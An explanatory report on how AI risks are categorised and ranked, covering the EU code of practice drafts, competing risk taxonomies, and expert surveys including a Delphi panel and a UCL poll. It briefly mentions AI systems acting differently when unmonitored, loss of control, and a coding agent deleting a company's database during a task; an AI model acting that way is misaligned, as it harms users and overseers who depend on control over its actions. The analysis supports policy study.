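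The biggest dispute was over the third draft in March 2025, when the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. Companies were to consider a risk on that list if it was reasonably foreseeable, but to select it for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs acknowledged these risks were serious but thought other parts of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets would address them better.

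CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and that a company building a product on someone else's model can seldom remove a bias from the model itself. The platform law's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law covers only companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and it does not require them to assess these risks. CDT also points out that the preamble to the AI Act mentions discrimination and privacy.

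The argument was about the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The chairs took them to mean that a harm isn't systemic if an older model could cause it just as well, however many people it affects. CDT thought the scale of the harm should count, because the AI Act says that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so at least some discrimination grows with capability. The chairs' reading is closer to the wording of the definition, but that research is a good reason not to assume that the definition excludes discrimination.

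Other participants also objected. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that optional treatment of fundamental rights would make the code unfit as a model for later technical standards. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, repeated an objection to the selected risks that the company had first made in 2024. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wanted developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society groups after the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

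The final version appeared in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, name four risks that every company must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, including control over models that create or improve other models
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

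Discrimination did not return to the main list. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints".

The legal definition did not by itself require four categories. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, followed the AI Act's definition and arrived at 13. Its purpose was to describe the threats in the literature, so a longer list was easier to justify than it was for the chairs, who were choosing duties that companies would have to carry out, including testing for every threat on the list.

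### Looking beyond the four

Companies that follow the code must still look for other systemic risks. Under the procedure that Samwald and colleagues set out, a company first compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, sexual images of children and concentration of power. It must also consider research, its own monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office.

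The company then examines each risk's nature and sources. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Other characteristics, such as speed or irreversibility, add to the concern. On this basis, the company decides which candidates are systemic, then writes scenarios for those and for the four compulsory risks.

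The duty to look for risks beyond the main list became stricter as that list shrank. Companies "may" add risks under the first draft, must consider a list of additional ones under the second, and must follow a set procedure for identifying them under the final version. This made it more likely that companies would have to consider concentration of power, which neither of the first two drafts had named.

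The code gives a company a good deal of discretion over risks outside its four categories. A developer considering voice fraud, for example, could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because criminals already copy voices with small, cheap programs. But if its new model could research thousands of families, place the calls and adapt to each victim without human help, the developer should reach a different conclusion. The code therefore requires developers to notice when an existing crime starts to depend on a new capability.

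When assessing concentration of power, a developer may have to judge whether its own success threatens society, and few companies would be comfortable concluding that it does. The AI Office can question the decision, but it starts from the company's analysis. It therefore matters whether a risk is compulsory or only an example.

The list can change, because the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on the final version of the Code of Practice*. The chairs had asked for regular reviews about that often, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the office to set up a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, because they had found that no one was responsible for doing so.

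### Two threats in five schemes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts eight risks into three groups. The first, malicious use, covers criminal activity with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The second, malfunctions, covers reliability problems and loss of control. The third, systemic risks, covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

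NIST published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. It groups the risks under 12 headings, including information about chemical and biological weapons, false statements that a model makes confidently, privacy, harmful bias, intellectual property and environmental impacts. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and left out more speculative risks from future systems, which helps explain why loss of control has no heading of its own.

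| Scheme | Main categories | Basis of the choice | AI-assisted fraud | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Synthesis of earlier lists | Own subdomain, with scams, blackmail and plagiarism | Own subdomain, with unfair distribution of benefits |
| UK institute | 6 domains | Fit with its mandate | Criminal misuse, with some overlap with human influence | No domain of its own; societal resilience is closest |
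| EU code | 4 compulsory risks, 5 broad types | Drafting and consultation under a legal definition | Not among the four; depends on a company's analysis | An example that companies must consider |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 8 risks in 3 groups | Expert review of the science | Criminal activity with AI-generated content | No heading of its own |
| NIST profile | 12 risks | Existing evidence about generative AI | No heading of its own; information integrity and security are closest | No heading of its own |

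Fraud is easiest to find in schemes organised around what criminals do. NIST's headings mostly describe properties of content and systems, so a fraud investigator would have to look under several of them. MIT's scheme has a subdomain for fraud, but it also includes cheating in education and humiliating sexual images, so a high rating doesn't show whether the rater was worried about fraud or one of these other harms. The British institute's published test of criminal misuse used written requests, such as one for advice on embezzlement, so it did not cover copied voices. The institute planned to add audio, images and video, and gave impersonation scams as one example.

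Only the MIT scheme has a separate category for concentration of power. The threat is hard to place in the other schemes because it can arise without a malfunction and perhaps without a crime. A model could pass every safety and reliability test and still give its owner too much power. An institute that organises its work around misuse and malfunction could therefore overlook this threat without ever having decided that it was minor.

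The same word can also mean different things in different schemes, so a minister who hears two expert bodies warn of "systemic risks" should check which risks each one means. The EU calls a biological attack a systemic risk if advanced models make it possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts biological attacks under malicious use and reserves "systemic" for broad effects such as changes in employment, which are not among the EU's four systemic risks. The 2025 edition also counted privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, as CDT pointed out during the dispute over the code, but neither has its own heading in the 2026 edition.

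### How the boundaries change a ranking

The way an institute groups threats can change their ranking even when the threats themselves stay the same. Suppose an institute ranks threats by expected harm. As in the earlier example, it estimates $100 million a year for the attack on the payments system and $50 million for voice fraud. It also estimates $40 million for forged invoices and $30 million for blackmail with fake photographs. If each threat has its own category, the payments attack ranks first. If the institute merges the other three into "criminal misuse", their total is $120 million and the payments attack drops to second place.

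The effect is just as clear in the MIT data. AI system safety has the largest share of risks of the seven domains, at 26%, but its six subdomains average only 4.3% each. Privacy and security has 12% of the risks, but its two subdomains average 6% each. When the domains are ranked by average subdomain share instead of total share, system safety falls from first to fourth, and privacy and security rises from fifth to first. These are shares of what people have written rather than estimates of harm, but estimates of harm would show the same effect.

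Overlap between categories causes a different problem. The most important overlap in the MIT scheme is between the subdomains "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The first covers people who use AI as a weapon or to make one. The second covers systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, including cyber offence, weapons development, deception and the ability to spread themselves. Saeri and colleagues place a harm in the first if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could come about through misuse, an AI system's conflicting goals or an accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly go in both.

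In the database, Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single subdomain that fitted it best, so they counted each risk only once. The subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks has 5% of the risks, joint seventh among the 24 subdomains, and the one for dangerous capabilities has 4%. If the team had merged the two, the result would have about 9% and tie for first place.

The rule of one place for each risk doesn't help when experts estimate the probability of harm for each category separately. An expert who is worried about biological weapons can reasonably include the same attack in both answers. The chance that at least one of two things happens is:

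P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose an expert estimates a 20% chance that dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 15% chance that weapons and cyberattacks will. If these outcomes never overlapped, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 35%. If every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 20%. The two estimates alone don't show which total is right. A government that added them, or funded each category in proportion to its estimate, might pay twice to prevent the same attack.

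A broadly defined category also has an advantage before anyone considers the evidence, because a catastrophe from any of several dangerous capabilities is at least as likely as a catastrophe from one of them alone. The 272 experts ranked both of these subdomains among the five most severe, with dangerous capabilities at the top. They may well be right about the danger, but the two rankings should not count as independent warnings.

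Merging the subdomains would remove the double counting but hide a difference that matters for testing. Evaluators need to know whether a model would help someone make a weapon and whether its safeguards would prevent it from helping, while the risk that a model will act against its developers' wishes requires them to know how it behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. It is better to keep the subdomains separate, ask the experts how much of each estimate comes from the same events, and recalculate the ranking with the two combined. If another threat then moves up or down several places, its original position depended partly on how the threats were categorized.

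## How do expert panels rank the threats, and how reliable are the rankings?

Researchers estimate the likelihood of a threat that has never happened by asking people who study it. They call this *expert elicitation* when they follow a fixed procedure, often asking for probabilities. A *Delphi study* is expert elicitation in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let anyone who misread a question correct their answer.

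Saeri and colleagues used this method in their June 2026 study of 272 experts. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. How much this should worry a government depends on how the study defined "catastrophe", who was on the panel, and whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well.

### Three rounds of questions

The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society groups. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes took part, according to the team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

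The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The average expert claimed to know about more than eight of the 24.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Putting 30 points on "severe" meant the expert saw a 30% chance that the harm would reach that level but no higher. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

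The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts received other experts' anonymous comments, AI-written summaries of those comments, and charts of the group's answers. One summary included the opinion that AI systems have no real goals. An expert objected that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task is in conflict with its user, whatever one calls the agent's aim. Another expert had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems, but changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments.

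214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The form came pre-filled with their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
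| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

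A risk could count as catastrophic because of any one of the ten kinds of harm. Human extinction qualifies, but so does a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. One expert observed that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, their losses would qualify, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The percentages below therefore give the chance of a catastrophe of any of these kinds, not just the chance of a million deaths.

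### What the panel concluded

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
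| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

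With pragmatic mitigations, the panel expected less harm from all 24 risks, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. The others are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Environmental harm ties for first in this scenario although it isn't among the top five under business as usual, and its position depends on the answers of just 34 people.

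Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers and averaging each one. The intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different set of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right. If 10,000 people shared the same mistaken belief, the interval around their average would be very narrow.

The exact count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information runs from below 10% to well above it, so another panel of the same kind might have put that risk on the other side of 10%. The researchers use 10% only as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

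The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were, and ranked information, finance and national security highest. Experts met the researchers' standard for consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such standard for the severity ratings, where experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was.

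### Three ways to misread the percentages

The 21.5% figure is the average of the probabilities that experts gave for a catastrophe. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports it as a share of scientists in the rest of its headline, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The average would be the same if every expert had answered 21.5%, or if about a fifth had been certain of a catastrophe and everyone else had ruled it out.

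A small group can also shift an average substantially. In a panel of 84, if ten experts are certain of a catastrophe and the other 74 put the chance at about 10%, the average is 21%. The median, or middle answer, is about 10%. A government would want to know whether the worry is widely shared or comes mostly from ten very worried people, but it can't tell from the average alone.

The third mistake is to treat the figures for separate risks as an estimate for AI as a whole. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel says the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. The panel never estimated the overall probability, and the range of possibilities is enormous. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were completely independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

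1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks overlapped completely, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding from their figures that this probability is high.

### Two threats with the same average

The study ranks risks by average severity, which can hide the difference between a steady problem and a possible disaster. Suppose a panel divides its 100 points for two threats as follows:

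| Level | AI-written malware | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 10 | 5 |
| 2 Minor | 20 | 10 |
| 3 Substantial | 30 | 55 |
| 4 Severe | 25 | 25 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 15 | 5 |
| **Average severity** | **3.15** | **3.15** |

The average is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability:

Malware: (1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.15

Fraud: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.55) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.05) = 3.15

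The two threats have the same average score, although malware is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe. They tie because the average treats every step on the 1-to-5 scale as equal, while the harms grow far faster than the scores. If a catastrophe means a loss of at least $100 billion, malware's 15% chance of one adds $15 billion to its expected harm, and the other threat's 5% chance adds $5 billion. The lower levels add very little to either figure, so an institute that ranked threats by expected harm would put malware well ahead.

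In the real study, the averages of the top five threats range from 3.44 to 3.49. That gap would close if the experts on dangerous capabilities moved an average of five points out of 100 from "severe" to "substantial". The order within the top five therefore means very little, and an institute should treat them as a group.

The choice of measure also affects which threats belong to the group. False information ranks fifth by average severity. But the panel gave a higher chance of catastrophe to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones (about 17%) and to governance failure (about 14%), and false information would rank seventh at best by that measure.

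The researchers also asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for such differences. Experts may overrate striking risks outside their own field, or they may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems quite likely for overreliance. One expert described it as a silent, gradual loss of critical judgment that would be very hard to reverse once institutions had come to depend on AI, and none of the ten kinds of harm describes this loss well. Before dropping a threat that scores low on severity but high on concern, an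 institute should find out which explanation applies.

### Who was on the panel

People who worry about AI risk are more likely to study it for a living, and probably more likely to answer a long survey about it. The researchers recruited participants in four ways but could track only direct invitations and referrals by other participants. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers also recruited through professional networks and an open self-nomination form.

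Nobody knows what the 80% of experts who did not respond would have answered. They may just have been busy. But suppose they would have put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 5% on average. If the whole panel had the same response rate, including them would reduce the estimate from 21.5% to about 8%.

Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Twelve experts worked for governments and nine for companies that develop the most advanced AI. A panel like this may know relatively little about, for example, fraud in languages that few of its members speak.

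Asking experts to rate only their own fields causes a different problem, because the ranking then compares answers from different people. Cyberattack specialists often think about successful attacks, which might make them more pessimistic about cyberattacks than privacy specialists are about privacy. They also know more about the defences, which might make them less worried. Because the averages are so close, either tendency could move a risk several places in the ranking.

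The researchers reply, reasonably, that people need specialist knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks and that rating all of them would have been too much work. Most experts rated several risks and the data are public, so anyone can run a partial check. If the experts who rated both cyberattacks and power centralization put them in the same order as the full panel did, differences between the two groups of raters probably don't explain the result.

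### An uneven scale

The severity scale classes financial losses of up to $10 billion as severe and losses of at least $100 billion as catastrophic, but it has no level for losses in between. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold and decided against adding a sixth level, which would have made the task harder.

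The threshold also does not specify whether the loss must come from a single event or may build up over five years. One expert wrote that financial scams using AI "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale contains no such figure, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, so the expert was presumably adding up the losses. An expert who assumed the loss must come from a single event would give a far lower probability, even if the two agreed about the facts.

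Another expert asked whether to count all the harm that AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. Without the formula, these patients might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. If they would have gone without the test, some of them might have died anyway, and the survey had no instructions on whether to count those deaths.

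The levels don't match across kinds of harm either. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties correspond to a loss of $100 million, or roughly $1 million per casualty. At the top of "severe", a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues add that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed beside it. The scale doesn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their charts and asked readers not to infer from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

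The researchers tested the scale with six experts, who thought aloud as they filled in the survey, and adjusted it based on their feedback. They accept that a single scale for 24 risks will inevitably be somewhat imprecise, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. That study would be worth doing before anyone uses these numbers to divide a budget.

### Mitigations that nobody specified

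The experts may have had different policies in mind, so the difference between the two scenarios may not be a reliable estimate of how much good policy would help. One expert who rated dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. One who rated power centralization assumed that the measures would address safety but not competition, and that competition law would move slowly.

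If many experts thought like these two, the comparison is unfair to power centralization. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell by seven percentage points, compared with about ten for dangerous capabilities, but the experts may have imagined strong measures against dangerous capabilities and hardly any against power centralization. Saeri and colleagues also note that higher estimates had more room to fall.

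They kept the description short on purpose. If they had specified, for example, spending a certain percentage of national income, experts might have focused on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. This is a fair defence of the wording, but with so short a description, the results can't show a minister which policy would reduce the risk.

### Experts and forecasters

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this every day. The Delphi panel made one set of forecasts for one five-year period, and the researchers did not choose its members for their record of accurate predictions. The panel's estimates for the lower levels of harm may be partly testable by 2030, at least for crimes that leave records.

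Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Superforecasters have an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, but they may lack the technical knowledge to distinguish one AI risk from another, and success in predicting elections and wars doesn't guarantee success with AI. The research therefore doesn't show which group is right about AI.

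In forecasting tournaments, where people compete to make accurate predictions, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. But one of the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted any that caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The stricter definition must account for part of the gap, but finding out how much would require asking both groups the same question.

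The researchers also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a forecast of 2% would count as consistent with the panel's 20%. The platform question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for money than the panel's.

Slattery told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." In his view, the results show what experts think is worth attention now. But the study also argues that many risk standards would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The standards it cites come from two American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study the records of similar ones, while the panel had much less evidence.

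Even if the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities were five times too high, the true figure would be about 4% over five years, and few people would want to live below a dam with that chance of failing. The estimates are too uncertain to settle which risk ranks first, but they are a good reason for a government to investigate these risks urgently.

### What 4,260 AI researchers said

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked a much broader group a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They used an online archive, also popular with company researchers, to collect the names of 165,226 people who had written papers in AI-related fields since 2020. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take part.

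The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 analysed responses amount to about 4% of the invitations, so self-selection could skew the results at least as much as in the Delphi study. Three-quarters of the respondents worked mostly on AI, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. They worked in at least 92 countries, but the survey was available only in English.

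Respondents answered the central question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the team, describes the work in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team tried software first but found that reading the answers themselves captured more. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

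No single worry dominated:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

Respondents were also fairly optimistic about AI overall. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that are already a clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

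### Why the two surveys differ

The results of the Delphi study and the UCL survey contradict each other less than they appear to, because the biggest difference is in the questions. Experts in the Delphi study seem to expect disaster, while those in the UCL survey seem mostly worried about misuse and jobs. But a researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of putting her friends out of work. She could reasonably name jobs as her main worry, even though a 5% chance of extinction would horrify a safety regulator.

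Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a poll in which the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of the respondents said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

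O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree. This objection applies less to the Delphi study, whose experts could spread their points over five levels and explain their answers in writing. Answers to an open question, however, don't show how likely or severe the respondent thinks the harm is. Karanam says that the value of the answers was not in their predictive power. The answers are therefore weak support for telling governments to put future risks aside.

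Even within the UCL survey, the form of the question affected the answers. When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, cybercrime was among their top three. When they described their main worry in their own words, only 1.2% named security and 0.9% named fraud. A list reminds people of threats that they take seriously but wouldn't have thought of first. Some who wrote "malicious use" may also have meant cybercrime, as Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific misuse.

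The way answers are categorized also affects the ranking. Existential risk has 3.4% of the answers, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) are counted separately. Together these five categories make up as much as 12%, depending on how many answers fall into more than one. That would put a broad category of "advanced AI and loss of control" ahead of malicious use. But grouping malicious use with misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly a quarter of the answers. The existential risk figure is accurate for its category, but it is a poor measure of how many researchers worry about losing control of AI.

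The two groups also differed in expertise, with the Delphi panel made up of specialists in AI risk and the UCL respondents mostly researchers who build, apply or study AI. The UCL answers varied with beliefs about the technology. Of those who thought human-level general AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), so a panel with more women might rank bias higher even without new evidence about it.

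More than a year passed between the surveys. Tech Brew points out that the UCL team asked its questions before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived. A 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, also came before relevant events. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that people lost control of advanced models in several incidents after the survey closed, and that she is sure these incidents would have influenced the results.

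AI researchers' opinions may have changed since 2024. More than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). But support for slowing development doesn't show which threats worry researchers most, and someone who sees more benefits than risks might still want to go slower. Finding out whether researchers have changed their minds would require asking the same questions again, preferably of the same people.

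## What do affected groups, the public and incident records add?

People who deal with a harm directly often know more about it than specialists in AI risk do. A bank clerk who tries to stop a suspicious transfer, for example, knows what the fraudster has told the victim to say. In Japan's ten interviews, a child-protection group could identify the exact kind of image that police found hard to act on.

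People who deal with a harm every day can describe how it happens, but they may misjudge how common it is. Staff on a fraud helpline, for example, rarely hear from people who have not lost money. Governments therefore also consult the wider public, study how people use AI, and collect incident reports.

### A survey of experts and a public consultation

In 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) surveyed experts and the public on thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a point, fixed in advance, above which a system needs extra safeguards. A threshold could be an amount of computing power used in training, a probability of harm, or an ability such as carrying out a cyberattack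 alone.

| | Expert survey | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 166 of 379 invited experts | 45 people who answered an open call |
| How they heard of it | Personal email | OECD.AI website, email and LinkedIn |
| Format | 98 statements to agree or disagree with | Six open questions |
| Dates | Mid-September to mid-October 2024 | 26 July to 1 October 2024 |

Most of the invited experts (268) belonged to the OECD's network, and the rest were well-known AI researchers. Universities, governments, companies and civil society each supplied between a fifth and just over a quarter of those who gave their details. Nearly two-thirds were men, and 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France.

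Anyone could join the consultation, but they first had to hear about it and, in nearly every case, log in to the website. The opening question asked which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers, and at least three of the 45 participants had also taken the expert survey. The consultation evidently reached people who already follow AI policy. People harmed by AI, such as a pensioner who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam, are unlikely to have read publications on risk thresholds.

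The two groups agreed that computing power is a poor measure of risk by itself. The experts were close to neutral on whether to have computing thresholds, averaging 0.28 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the consultation, three people thought such thresholds were enough on their own, four strongly opposed them, and 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold.

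The consultation participants and the surveyed experts differed more in what else they wanted to measure. Fourteen participants named the setting in which people use a system and the number of people it reaches, and five named its economic effects. The expert survey concentrated on computing power, models' abilities and estimates of risk. Setting and reach matter because the same voice-copying program poses little danger in a film studio and much more in a free phone app with 50 million users.

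The format probably explains part of this difference, since the experts responded to prepared statements and the others wrote freely. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and so may have implied that they were. Some consultation participants questioned whether risk thresholds were usable in practice, because there is no agreed way to calculate the probabilities.

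Experts' views also differed by employer. Company experts slightly opposed using computing thresholds to select systems for closer examination (−0.17), while other experts supported it (0.79). Company experts were also much less supportive of a requirement to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33). An institute that adds a public consultation to an expert panel still needs to check who employs the panel's members.

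### What people fear and what they will accept

When the experts rated who should help set thresholds, they gave academic and research institutions 1.43, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. Some participants warned that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

That objection is reasonable if the question is whether a model could help someone attack a power station, but much weaker if the question is how much harm people should have to put up with. Engineers can estimate how many people a dam failure would kill, but they aren't trained to judge how small the chance of failure must be before a town should agree to live below the dam.

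A survey about fear doesn't show what people will accept either. Someone may name voice fraud as her greatest worry but refuse a 24-hour delay on large bank transfers, even if it would halve the fraud. She may rarely think about chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, yet consider even one case a year too many. Her fears depend partly on how likely she thinks a harm is, but what she will accept also depends on what she gets in return, whether she had a choice, and who suffers.

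The experts gave only mild support to three ways of setting a limit on risk: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring the limit from risks that people already take, such as driving. There is good reason to be wary of this last method, because the grandmother in the voice fraud, unlike a driver, neither chose to use the technology that put her at risk nor gained anything from it.

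The survey and the consultation covered what kinds of threshold to have, who should set them, and what should happen when a system exceeds one, but not where the limits should be. A government that wants the public's view on the limits has to ask in another way.

An opinion poll of a representative sample would reach people who never visit an OECD website, but many of them would be answering a question they had not thought about before. In a public deliberation, organisers recruit a cross-section of the population, let them question specialists and discuss the matter, and then ask for their conclusions. This suits questions about acceptable harm, because participants can learn the drawbacks of a limit before they choose it. But the organisers' choice of specialists can steer the result, and a few dozen people are too few to show how opinion divides across a country.

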